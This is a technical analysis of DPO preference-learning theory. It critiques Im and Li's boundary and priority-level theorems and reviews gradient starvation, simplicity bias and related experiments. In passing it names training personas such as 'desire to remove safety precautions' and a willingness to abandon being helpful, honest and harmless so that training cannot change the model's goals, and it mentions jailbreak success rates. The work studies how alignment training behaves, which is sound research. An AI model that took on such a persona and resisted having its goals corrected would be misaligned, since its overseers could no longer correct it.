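The proof first bounds the error in the sample means. Because the variance in any direction is at most $c_vd^{1/2-2v}$, a tail bound places each sample mean within $d^{\Delta-v}$ of the true mean. This error is $d^{-v}$ times the separation, so a larger $v$ means a smaller relative error. The first update follows the difference of the sample means, so its cosine similarity with $\mu_+-\mu_-$ is at least $1-4d^{-v}$. The weakness in the tail bound affects these theorems as well as the lower bound on weight change.

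Later updates are harder to control because the weights $\sigma(-m)$ no longer all equal one half. If the fitting statements have slightly larger weights on average than the others, the update contains a small multiple of a whole embedding as well as the difference of the means, $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Embeddings can be much longer than this difference, so even a slight imbalance can turn the update away from it. The limit $T$ on the number of steps prevents this. When $d^{-v}$ and $d^{\Delta-1/2}$ are both at most 1/16, by the proof's estimate, every weight stays within 0.00016 of one half until the window ends. Each update then has a cosine similarity of at least $1-13d^{-v}$ with $\mu_+-\mu_-$.

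The lower limit on $v$ ensures that $d^{-v}\le 1/16$. The useful part of each update is at least $\beta\eta/8$ times the separation, and the error is at most $\beta\eta/16$ times the separation, so at least half of the useful part remains. The upper limit, $v\le\tfrac12-\Delta$, keeps the exponent in $T$ from becoming negative.

It remains to add the updates to the starting vector. $B(t)$ is the sum of $B(0)$, whose cosine is $\phi$, and $2\Delta w(t)$, whose cosine is at least $1-13d^{-v}$. When $\phi\ge0$, the cosine of the sum is at least the average of these two values, weighted by the lengths of the vectors:

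$$\cos\big(B(t),\,\mu_+-\mu_-\big)\;\ge\;\phi+(1-13d^{-v}-\phi)\,\frac{\|2\Delta w(t)\|}{\|B(0)\|+\|2\Delta w(t)\|}.$$

Im and Li put their lower bound on weight change into the numerator and their upper bound into the denominator, which gives Theorem 4.2.

The averaging step can fail when $\phi$ is negative, a case Theorem 4.2 does not exclude. Suppose $B(0)$ points exactly opposite to $\mu_+-\mu_-$ and every update points exactly in the direction of $\mu_+-\mu_-$. The updates shorten $B(t)$ without turning it, so the cosine stays at −1 until they have cancelled the starting vector, but the theorem's formula gives an immediate increase. Theorem 4.2 therefore needs the assumption $\phi\ge0$ as well, and neither theorem covers models whose boundary starts out pointing the wrong way, which are the models that most need the training.

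For the last step, let $S$ be the lower bound on the cosine after $T$ steps. Split the unit vector along $B(T)$ into a part along $\mu_+-\mu_-$, with length at least $S$, and a part perpendicular to it, with length at most $\sqrt{1-S^2}$. The first part contributes at least $Sh$ towards the correct answer. The second could count against it by as much as $\sqrt{1-S^2}\,\|g(x)\|$, if it happened to line up with the statement's embedding. The model therefore classifies the statement correctly if

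$$h\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{1-S^2}}{S}\,\|g(x)\|.$$

### How far the boundary turns

The paper gives no figure for the size of the turn, but a little algebra supplies one. Substituting $t=T$ into Theorem 4.2, and writing $u$ for $d^{-v}$, gives a guaranteed rise in the cosine of

$$\frac{u\,(1-13u-\phi)}{576\,\beta'c_n'\|B(0)\|+3}.$$

If $\phi$ is not negative, the guaranteed rise is at most $u(1-13u)/3$, which reaches its maximum of $1/156$, or about 0.0064, at $u=1/26$. For a boundary vector that starts perpendicular to the difference of the means, the guaranteed turn is therefore less than 0.4 of a degree. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, more than twice the largest guaranteed rise.

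Part of this weakness comes from loose steps in the proof. Using the lower bound on $\|2\Delta w\|$ in both the numerator and the denominator replaces the 3 in the formula with $u$. The proof's estimates also allow a constant of about 6 instead of 13. These changes would help a great deal if $B(0)$ were zero, because the first update alone would then determine the boundary.

The two improvements help much less once the starting model favours one answer. Suppose its log-odds between "Yes" and "No" are at least 1 in absolute value for just one statement, a split of 73 to 27 or wider. No embedding in the proof is longer than $2c_n\sqrt d$, so log-odds this large put a lower bound on $\|B(0)\|$, and the term $576\beta'c_n'\|B(0)\|$ must be at least $288\beta/u$. Since $u\le1/16$, this is at least 46 at $\beta=0.01$. Even with both improvements, the guaranteed rise is then below 0.001.

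The length of the window also needs some care. Im and Li describe the number of steps as inversely proportional to the separation. That is true if $c_n'$ stays fixed, which means that better-separated behaviours also have proportionally larger embeddings. It is more natural to compare behaviours whose embeddings have the same overall size, so that $c_n$ stays fixed. Substituting $c_n'=c_nd^{1/2-\Delta}$ gives

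$$T=\frac{d^{-v}}{72\,\beta'^2\eta c_n},$$

and the separation has disappeared, except that it still limits the choice of $v$. On this comparison a better-separated behaviour does not need fewer steps. Its boundary turns further in the same number of steps.

At the largest learning rate that the theorem permits, $T$ is at most 1/288, so the window does not contain a whole step. A smaller learning rate gives more steps, but each is proportionally shorter, so the total turn stays the same. For example, with $\beta=0.01$, $c_n=1$, $v=1/3$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the window at $d=4096$ lasts about 210 steps.

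### No statement can meet the margin condition

So far the problem has been a small guarantee. Theorem 4.3 has a more serious one, which arises just after the inequality for $h$. Im and Li simplify its right-hand side by dropping the factor $\sqrt{1-S^2}$ and replacing $\|g(x)\|$ with its upper limit, $2c_n\sqrt d$. The condition becomes

$$h\;\ge\;\frac{2c_n\sqrt d}{S}.$$

Dropping a factor below 1 makes the condition stricter, so the step is valid. But $h$ is the component of the embedding in one direction, so it can't exceed the embedding's length, which the same proof limits to $2c_n\sqrt d$. Since $S$ is less than 1 under the theorem's assumptions, the required $h$ is always greater than this limit.

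The size of the mismatch depends on where the boundary starts. If $\phi=0$, a statement would have to lie at least 156 times as far along $\mu_+-\mu_-$ as the longest permitted embedding could reach, and if $\phi=0.5$, nearly twice as far. No statements meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem is true but guarantees only an accuracy of at least 0%. Im and Li last revised the preprint in August 2024, and neither its revision history nor its ICML page lists a correction.

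With the missing factor restored, the condition $h/\|g(x)\|\ge\sqrt{1-S^2}/S$ can be met when $S$ is at least 0.71, because the right-hand side is then at most 1. For smaller $S$, the condition still excludes every statement.

The full repair uses the fact that the perpendicular part of $B(T)$ can act only on the perpendicular part of the embedding. By Pythagoras, that part has length $\sqrt{\|g(x)\|^2-h^2}$, not $\|g(x)\|$. The model is then sure to classify the statement correctly if

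$$Sh\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-S^2}\,\sqrt{\|g(x)\|^2-h^2}.$$

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in $h^2$ gives the repaired condition,

$$\frac{h}{\|g(x)\|}\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-S^2}.$$

This condition can be met for any positive $S$. Geometrically, if $B(T)$ is within 30 degrees of the ideal direction, every fitting statement whose embedding is within 60 degrees of that direction is on the correct side, and so is every non-fitting statement whose embedding is within 60 degrees of the opposite direction. In general, the two angles add up to 90 degrees.

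The repaired theorem is no longer empty, but very little of the accuracy it guarantees comes from training. When $\phi=0.5$, the same argument applied before any training covers statements for which $h/\|g(x)\|$ is at least 0.8660. After $T$ steps the threshold is 0.8651 at best, so almost all of the guaranteed accuracy was already guaranteed at the start. When $\phi=0$, the threshold after training is 0.99998, so the theorem covers a statement only if its embedding points almost exactly along the difference of the means.

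### Real embeddings and the worst case

The ratio $h/\|g(x)\|$ does not change if we multiply all embeddings by a constant, so we can estimate it for a real model regardless of the theorem's limits on their size. If the two group means are equally long, a statement at its group's mean has an $h$ of half the separation. The average embedding length on Llama-3.1-8B is 139.6, which gives a ratio of about 0.065 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 0.018 for "desire to remove safety precautions". For the guarantee to cover such statements, $S$ would have to be at least 0.998 for the first behaviour and 0.9998 for the second, which means the boundary vector would have to be within about 4 degrees and 1 degree of the ideal direction, respectively.

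These ratios are small because most of an embedding's length comes from a component that all the statements share. This component does not help distinguish fitting from non-fitting statements, but it counts in full towards $\|g(x)\|$. For each statement, the proof must cover the worst case, in which the perpendicular part of $B(T)$ lines up with that statement. A single vector cannot line up with the scatter of hundreds of statements at once, so the worst case is too pessimistic for most of them.

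An average-case calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. Suppose also that the two means are equally long and that $B(T)$ has no component along their midpoint. If the cosine is exactly $S$, the expected accuracy is

$$N\!\left(\frac{S\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}{2s}\right),$$

where $N$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Spreading Llama-3.1-8B's typical distance of 41 from the mean evenly over 4,096 directions gives $s\approx0.64$.

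| Cosine $S$ | Smallest $h/\lVert g(x)\rVert$ that the repaired condition covers | Average-case accuracy, separation 5.09 | Average-case accuracy, separation 18.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.99998 | 51% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 65% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 88% | above 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

At a cosine of 0.1, the boundary vector is 84 degrees from the ideal direction but classifies 92% of the statements correctly for the better-separated behaviour. The repaired condition covers none of the typical statements at any cosine in the table. At a cosine of 0.006, which is close to the largest rise in Theorem 4.2 for a boundary vector that starts perpendicular to the ideal direction, even the average-case model does little better than guessing.

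The percentages are illustrations, not predictions for Llama, because real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and a shared bias towards "Yes" or "No" can lower accuracy. The vector to the midpoint between the two means has a length of about 133. If the perpendicular part of $B(T)$ has a cosine of 0.01 with that vector, every statement's score shifts by about 1.3 in the same direction. For the separation of 18.26 and $S=0.1$, the part of the score that distinguishes the two kinds of statement is only about 0.9. The shift puts nearly all statements of one kind on the correct side and about three quarters of the other kind on the wrong side, so accuracy falls from 92% to about 63%.

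### What the theorems still support

Theorem 4.2 still holds qualitatively when $\phi\ge0$, provided that the sample means are accurate enough. Gradient descent initially turns the boundary towards the difference of the means, and for embeddings of a given size, greater separation between the means makes the boundary turn faster. Lower variance makes the direction of the updates more reliable. The average-case formula also depends on both quantities, through the ratio of separation to spread. This agrees with the order in which the loss fell for Im and Li's five behaviours, although loss curves do not test an accuracy guarantee directly.

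However, neither theorem gives an accuracy figure that a developer could use, such as 90% after a given number of steps, because the window ends far too early. The average reward margin at the end of the window is about one millionth, which at $\beta=0.01$ means that training has changed the log-odds between "Yes" and "No" by only about 0.0001 on average.

If the starting model favours the wrong answer by 95 to 5, training must change the log-odds by about 3 to correct it. At $\beta=0.01$, that is a reward margin of 0.03, roughly 35,000 times the average margin at the end of the window. Yet a margin of 0.03 on every pair would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.678, which is still early in training by the usual measure. A useful theorem would have to stay valid until margins are large enough to correct the starting model's errors, but not until training converges.

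## Several behaviours in one dataset: which are learned first

Real preference datasets mix many behaviours, such as being polite, refusing dangerous requests and admitting ignorance. Training on each behaviour changes the same weights, so how quickly a model learns one can depend on the others.

### The priority level

Suppose a dataset contains $K$ behaviours with $n$ yes/no statements each, and let $b_i$ be the difference between the mean embeddings of behaviour $i$'s fitting and non-fitting statements. Before training, every margin is 0 and every statement has the same weight. The first joint update to the "Yes" row is therefore the average of the updates that the behaviours would produce separately:

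$$\Delta w(1)=\frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,\bar b,\qquad \bar b=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} b_i .$$

Averaging the resulting margins over behaviour $i$'s statements, as in the single-behaviour case, gives

$$\bar m_i(1)=\frac{\beta^2\eta}{4}\;\bar b\cdot b_i=\frac{\beta^2\eta}{4K}\Big(\|b_i\|^2+\sum_{j\ne i} b_j\cdot b_i\Big).$$

The first term in the bracket is the squared separation of the behaviour itself. The other terms come from the rest of the dataset, and they can help or hurt. Im and Li turn this into a score, the priority level:

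$$P_i=\frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|},$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the $b_i$. The score lies between −1 and 1. Its denominator is the same for every behaviour in a dataset, so it ranks them by how much the first update helps each one. It says nothing about absolute speed: doubling every $b_i$ quadruples every gain but leaves all the priority levels unchanged.

In this example, behaviour A has $b_A=(4,0)$ and behaviour B has a separation of 1. The table shows what happens as B's direction changes. The gains are shown without the common factor $\beta^2\eta/4$.

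| $b_B$ | Angle between $b_A$ and $b_B$ | $\bar b$ | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 90° | (2, 0.5) | 8 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | 120° | (1.75, 0.44) | 7 | −0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 60° | (2.25, 0.44) | 9 | 1.5 |

In the perpendicular case, A gains 16 times as much as B, and their priority levels are 0.97 and 0.06. A does not interfere with B here. B would gain 1 if trained alone, and it gains half of that in the mix only because half of the data concerns something else.

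At 120 degrees, the first step makes B worse. With equal numbers of statements, this happens whenever the cosine of the angle is less than −(B's separation / A's separation). For the two behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B with separations of 5.09 and 18.26, that means any angle above about 106 degrees. The better-separated behaviour never gets worse in a mix of two. At 60 degrees, B improves more than it would with a dataset only about B.

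In larger mixes, the cross terms can matter more than a behaviour's own separation. If B is mixed with 99 behaviours that each have a separation of 4, its own term is still 1, while the others contribute 396 times their average cosine with B. An average cosine of about −0.0025 would cancel B's gain. So with many behaviours, separation alone is a poor guide to which the model learns first, and we also need the angles.

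Even at the first step, an average gain can hide a loss for one group of statements, as it can with a single behaviour. In a mix, the other behaviour can cause that loss. Suppose the two Llama-3.1-8B behaviours above have perpendicular $b$'s and nearly the same midpoint between their group means, about 133 from the origin. If the better-separated behaviour's two means differ in length by just 0.1, its part of the update cancels the gain for one whole group of the other behaviour's statements.

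The optimiser also matters because AdamW's first step depends on the signs of $\bar b$'s coordinates but not their sizes. In both the perpendicular and 120-degree cases, that step is along (1, 1). In the perpendicular case, A's lead shrinks from 16-fold to fourfold. In the 120-degree case, B gains about 0.37, whereas plain gradient descent would have set it back. These results depend on the choice of axes, but they show that a priority level computed from $\bar b$ can have the wrong sign when training uses AdamW.

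### The paired-persona experiments

Im and Li tested their prediction by training on two personas at once and plotting the loss for each. On Llama-2-7B, the pair with a large priority gap was "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that" and "risk seeking". The pair with a small gap was "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam". With the embeddings frozen, the loss fell faster for the higher-priority persona, and the two curves were further apart for the large-gap pair. With full fine-tuning using AdamW, the curves again differed clearly for the large-gap pair and were similar for the small-gap pair.

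Mistral-7B was fully fine-tuned on two other pairs of behaviours. Both pairs included a "desire to cooperate with different AIs to achieve its goals". The large-gap pair added a willingness to abandon being helpful, honest and harmless if that keeps training from changing the model's goals, and the small-gap pair added "has strong aesthetic preferences". The losses for the two behaviours again separated more in the large-gap pair, and in the small-gap pair they stayed very close for most of training.

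These results support the prediction, but they cover only two pairs per model and are shown as loss curves, without the priority levels or the angles. They also lack a comparison with training on each persona separately, which is needed to test the theory. If the $b$'s are perpendicular, each persona is learned at a rate set by its own separation, so separate training would give curves in the same order. The experiments therefore confirm that separation matters in a mix, but not that the *other* behaviour in the mix matters, which is what the dot product adds.

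A better test would keep one persona's statements fixed and change only its partner. The persona's separation, labels and importance would stay constant while its priority level changed, and a partner at a wide enough angle should make the persona's loss rise at first. The two Mistral pairs come close to this design because they share a persona, but Im and Li compare losses within each pair, not the shared persona's loss across pairs.

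### How long the lead lasts

A priority level describes one step. For later steps, we can return to the idealised case with one embedding for each group of statements. If the midpoint between a behaviour's two embeddings is also perpendicular to every $b_j$, each behaviour has a single margin $m_i$, which obeys

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2\eta}{2K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma(-m_j)\;b_j\cdot b_i ,$$

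with $t$ counted in steps. For perpendicular behaviours only the term with $j=i$ survives. Writing $s_i$ for the separation $\|b_i\|$, the solution is

$$m_i+e^{m_i}-1=\frac{\beta^2\eta}{2K}\,s_i^2\,t .$$

While the margin is small, the left side is close to $2m_i$, so the margin grows in proportion to $s_i^2$, and a behaviour with four times the separation has 16 times the margin. Once the margin is large, $e^{m_i}$ dominates and the margin grows only with the logarithm of $s_i^2t$. The gap between the margins of two behaviours whose separations differ by a factor of four then settles at $\ln 16 = 2\ln 4$, about 2.8. The next table shows A and B from the perpendicular case, with time in units that make the right-hand side equal to $t$ for B.

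| Time | Margin of A | Margin of B | Gap | Weight of an A pair, $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight of a B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.44 | 2.22 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 2.18 | 2.87 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 7.37 | 4.57 | 2.80 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |

The last two columns show why the gap stops growing. The logistic loss gives less weight to a pair as its margin increases, so the relative weight shifts from A's pairs to B's. By time 10, a B pair has 16 times the weight of an A pair. This offsets A's advantage in squared separation, and from then on the two margins grow at almost the same speed. B's margin stays smaller, however, and takes 16 times as long as A's to reach any given value.

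How much the order of learning affects accuracy depends on which accuracy we measure. In the idealised case, both margins are positive from the first step, so implicit-reward accuracy is perfect for both A and B. Ranking accuracy is imperfect at first if the starting model favours the wrong answers, because the margin has to grow large enough to outweigh that preference. With the 95-to-5 leaning from the earlier example, the required margin is about 0.03, which A reaches at time 0.004 and B at time 0.06. Between those times, the model ranks A's pairs correctly and B's incorrectly. Afterwards it ranks both correctly, however large the gap in margin becomes. The order of learning therefore lowers accuracy mainly when training stops early.

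Developers usually stop after one or two epochs, which Im and Li describe as standard practice because longer training risks overfitting. With the frozen embeddings, $\beta=0.1$ and the learning rate of 0.0008 used earlier, one pass over 2,000 statements, taken one at a time, would bring the margins at separations of 18.26 and 5.09 to about 0.57 and 0.05. The ratio between them would still be 11, compared with 13 at the start, so training would have hardly begun to shift towards the slower behaviour. A faster optimiser would get further in the same epoch.

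Pairs in ordinary preference data are also learned at widely different times. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a held-out pair as learned by a DPO-trained model at the step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4. In one-epoch runs with $\beta=0.01$, this step ranged from 1 to 948 across 300 test pairs, so a standard epoch can end just as the model is learning its slowest pairs. The pairs were learned in much the same order across four models and ten training subsets per model.

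Conflicting behaviours take longer to learn. In a numerical solution of the 120-degree case, B's margin falls until A's reaches about 1.1. It returns to zero only when A's margin is about 1.8, by which time A's loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.16. B then improves steadily, because some directions in the plane increase both margins. A developer who stopped training before B's margin returned to zero would find B worse than in the reference model.

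Under full fine-tuning, the $b_i$ themselves change. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* attributes the loss of linear separability under DPO partly to features rotating and weakening. Rotation changes the angles between behaviours, so priority levels computed before training may become inaccurate as training proceeds.

### Several cues in one pair

In the equations above, learning A does not reduce the weight on B's pairs, because each statement belongs to one behaviour and its weight falls only when the model learns that statement. A real pair may involve several behaviours at once, for example when the preferred answer is more accurate, longer and better formatted.

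Suppose every preferred response is both longer and more accurate than the rejected one, and that these two cues separate the embeddings by 4 and 1 in perpendicular directions. Then $b=(4,1)$ for the whole dataset, and in the idealised case every update points along $b$. Length contributes 16/17 of the margin and accuracy 1/17. When the total margin reaches 5.05, accuracy contributes only 0.30 of it, and the weight of every pair has fallen to 0.006. With separate pairs for each cue, the weaker cue had a margin of 2.18 by this point. On a new pair where the accurate answer is the shorter one, the two contributions have opposite signs and the margin is −4.5, so the model strongly prefers the inaccurate answer despite its near-perfect training accuracy.

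This is gradient starvation. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. They study very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in the parameters, trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. Let $s_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

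$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

so that making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2. Their theorem proves this for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the examples where they occur. If each feature has its own example, the response to it depends only on its own strength, and there is no starvation. Perpendicular personas with separate statements resemble this second case, so Im and Li's experiments concern the order of learning and tell us little about starvation.

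How often a behaviour appears in the dataset also affects how early it is learned. If behaviour $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the dataset, the first update follows $\sum_i p_ib_i$, and a perpendicular behaviour gains in proportion to $p_is_i^2$. B would need 16 times as many pairs as A to gain as much on the first step.

Multi-dimensional preference training has the same coupling when the scores for several qualities go into one sigmoid. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) points out that confidence about any one dimension can send the whole gradient to zero, and calls the resulting imbalance "gradient domination". This argument is based on the formula and does not measure how often the problem occurs.

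Closely related work studies simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first and sometimes nothing else. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a simple feature and more complex ones all predict the label perfectly. In one dataset, each image in the first class combines a handwritten 0 with a car, and each image in the second combines a handwritten 1 with a truck. Randomising the simple feature after training reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising the complex ones made no difference. The pattern held across architectures, optimisers and forms of regularisation.

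That result is more extreme than starvation in the linear example, where the weaker cue still got a seventeenth of the margin. It may also be less general than it looks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such studies use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general rigorous definition. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an approach based on spectral dynamics does get networks to use the car-and-truck half of the images.

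According to the review in *Position* (2026), an argument for studying training dynamics, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent first learn differences between class means, which is what embedding separation measures, then covariances, and only later more complicated structure. But *Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which are often simple in natural data, rather than simple ones as such. In an experiment described in *Representation biases* (2025), pre-training on the hard feature reversed the order of learning and narrowed the gap between the easy and hard features in the network's representations, though order did not explain the whole gap.

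### Length and formatting

Length and formatting are plausible candidates for the dominant cue in preference data because they are easy to detect in almost any answer and often correlate with the preferred label. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), length alone gave preference learning a "trivial shortcut" when the pairs came from certain Qwen or Gemma models. Stylistic features such as bolding and hash marks also separated clearly in answers to maths problems.

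*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the effects of one such cue, response length. Its developers wanted longer reasoning, so their selection rule favoured long responses and required the preferred response to have the longer final answer. DPO restored the 8-billion-parameter model's missing reasoning and raised its average benchmark score from 48.99 to 59.18. But the benchmark prompt asked for a single-letter reply, and the share of answers that complied fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. The developers attribute this drop to the selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions. The case shows how thoroughly DPO can pick up length, but it doesn't show whether DPO favours an easy cue over a hard one, because the labels contained no information about compliance.

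Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) compare style and substance more directly in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. They froze two Gemma-2 models and trained a small adapter that turns internal features up or down. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many components that people can often label. They trained the adapter with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. After training, they switched off the adapter's effect on one category of features at a time.

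| Model | Loss with the full adapter | Without style features | Without alignment features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.58 | 5.12 | 2.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.67 |

Style here includes list formatting and punctuation, while alignment includes concepts such as honesty and safety. Per feature, switching off style raised the loss about 37 times as much as switching off alignment on the smaller model, and nearly six times as much on the larger one. In some cases the automated labels agreed only moderately with human ones, and the experiment measures what the adapter relied on at the end, not what it learned first. Still, starvation would produce roughly this result if style were the more separable cue.

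Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) come closest to linking separability, training speed and the quality of the trained model. They ran DPO on six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using safety-related prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. In another, the model wrote all the answers, and a reward model picked the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. A linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly in the GPT-4o dataset, and training loss there fell to nearly zero within a few steps. In the self-written dataset, the two kinds of answer overlapped more and the loss fell slowly. Yet after training on the GPT-4o dataset, 30% to 66% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 29% after training on the self-written one.

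Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial cues, but they could not identify them. In a similar dataset, where the preferred answers came from the original human-labelled data, jailbreaks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after cleaning up the formatting and 53% after matching relevance. With only 100 test prompts, differences of two points are too small to be meaningful. Removing the obvious differences that might have made these pairs easy to separate, one at a time, did not make the models safer.

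### How much of the order comes from separation

Few of these experiments vary separation while holding everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues' datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and in how much those answers differ from what the model would write itself, and either difference could affect safety directly. Safety was best at moderate separability, and Wang and colleagues suggest that hard-to-separate pairs may contain weak or contradictory labels. If so, separability and label quality vary together in their data, and we cannot tell which one matters by comparing the datasets.

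Gao and colleagues' finding of a stable learning order leaves a similar gap. They did not test whether embedding separation explains the order, so the pairs learned late might be subtle, mislabelled or unlike the rest of the data. When they flipped the labels of the 40% of training pairs with the highest validation loss, performance did not recover, which is evidence against mislabelling as the main cause. The test is imprecise, however, because flipping that many labels also makes the correct ones among them wrong.

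Im and Li warn that the behaviours DPO favours may not be the ones people care about most. The weakly separated "desire to remove safety precautions" is one example. It does not show that safety-relevant traits are generally harder to separate, so a developer would need to measure separation for each model and dataset.

A study of image classification is closer to the missing experiment. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that when some groups of examples are more complex for a model than others, the gaps in its performance between groups can widen, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcuts. A version for preference data would vary only the separation, using equally important behaviours, equal numbers of pairs and labels checked by hand.

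## From training pairs to new pairs, with clean and with noisy labels

The guarantees so far concern the pairs a model trains on. To say something about new pairs, we need to know how training on one pair changes the margin of another. With frozen embeddings and single-token answers, the equation for training margins also answers this. If a new pair has prompt $\tilde x$ and margin $\tilde m$, then

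$$\tau\,\frac{d\tilde m}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\;\tilde s_i\;g(x_i)\cdot g(\tilde x).$$

The factor $\tilde s_i$ compares the two pairs' answers as before. It is 2 if the answers match, −2 if they are swapped, and 1 or −1 if the pairs share only one answer.

Suppose one training statement fits and the other does not, and their embeddings have dot products of 0.9 and 0.7, respectively, with the embedding of a new fitting statement. At the start of training, both weights are one half, so the new pair's margin rises at a rate of $\frac{\beta^2}{2\tau}\cdot\frac12\cdot 2(0.9-0.7)=0.1\,\beta^2/\tau$. If the dot products were swapped, the margin would fall at the same rate, and the model would get the new pair wrong.

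*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024), formerly titled *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, uses this equation to bound the error on new pairs. Its main results were Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 in the 2024 version. The September 2025 revision changes their conditions and renumbers them 4.2 and 4.3, so they are easy to confuse with the boundary theorems of the learning-dynamics paper.

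### A model with many concepts

The theorems apply to a dataset with $K$ concepts, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. Each concept has one cluster of statements that fit it and one of statements that don't. Each cluster has $Q$ training examples, so there are $N=2KQ$ in total. For concept $i$, the embeddings in the two clusters follow normal distributions with means $c+e_i$ and $c-e_i$ and the same standard deviation $\rho$ in every direction.

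All embeddings share the vector $c$, which has length $\ell$. The concept vectors $e_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other, so every concept has a separation of 2. All statements in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected answers, but no two concepts may use the same pair of answers. $Z$ is the largest number of times any one token appears among the answers.

The revised training theorem requires

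$$\tfrac14\le\ell\le\tfrac12,\qquad Z\le\frac{1}{4\ell^2},\qquad d\le 5Q,\qquad \rho\le\frac{1}{32\sqrt Q}.$$

With high probability, every training margin then satisfies

$$\frac{\beta^2}{8K\tau}\,t\;\le\;m_j(t)\;\le\;\frac{5\beta^2}{K\tau}\,t\qquad\text{for}\quad t\le\tau_1=\frac{K\tau\log 3}{5\beta^2}.$$

At time $\tau_1$, all the margins lie between 0.027 and 1.10. They are all positive, so implicit-reward accuracy on the training pairs is 100%.

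The proof works because training on either of a concept's two clusters raises the margins in both. Two statements from the same cluster have a dot product of about $1+\ell^2$ and matching answers, so each raises the other's margin. Statements from opposite clusters have a negative dot product, about $\ell^2-1$, but their answers are also swapped, so the two minus signs cancel and each still raises the other's margin. Until some margin reaches $\log 3$, every weight $\sigma(-m)$ is at least one quarter, which guarantees a minimum upward push on every margin. The proof shows that random scatter and the other concepts can remove at most three quarters of this push, so every margin keeps rising.

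A new statement near the mean of its cluster has almost the same dot products as the training statements there, so its margin rises too. The model can get it wrong only if one of those dot products is unusually far from its expected value. Adding up the chances of this gives the revised bound on the error for new pairs at time $\tau_1$, for $Q\ge40$:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

### Time, examples and the logarithm of K

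The guaranteed time $\tau_1$ is proportional to $K$ and does not depend on $Q$, which cancels from Im and Li's formula once we substitute $N=2KQ$. Their 2024 version nevertheless states that more samples per cluster reduce the training time. With $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, $\tau_1$ is about 2,200 full-batch steps for one concept and 35,000 for sixteen.

This slowdown is per step, because each of $K$ equally common concepts supplies only $1/K$ of the average gradient. If the number of examples per concept stays the same, adding concepts makes the dataset larger, so at a fixed batch size an epoch has proportionally more steps. Each concept therefore gets as much training per epoch as before.

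For a single concept, the 2024 version's error bound, $2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$, falls below 1 only at about 5.6 billion examples per cluster, while the revised bound does so at 609. This improvement requires clusters to be at most an eighth as wide as before, and the limits on $\ell$ and $Z$ mean that a token can appear at most four times among the answers. The next table shows how many examples would bring the revised bound below 5%.

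| Concepts $K$ | Examples per cluster $Q$ | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 1,528 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2.2 million |

Each tenfold increase in $K$ adds about 115 examples per cluster, and this logarithmic growth is the "scaling law" in the paper's subtitle. For ten concepts, Im and Li say that near-zero error requires more than 875 samples per value, but $Q$ counts only one of a value's two clusters, so the number per value is about 1,760.

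However, the error bound holds only with a certain probability, which the theorem puts at no less than

$$1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\big(\tfrac{c'\sqrt Q}{5},\,\tfrac{Q^{3/4}}{256}\big)\Big)$$

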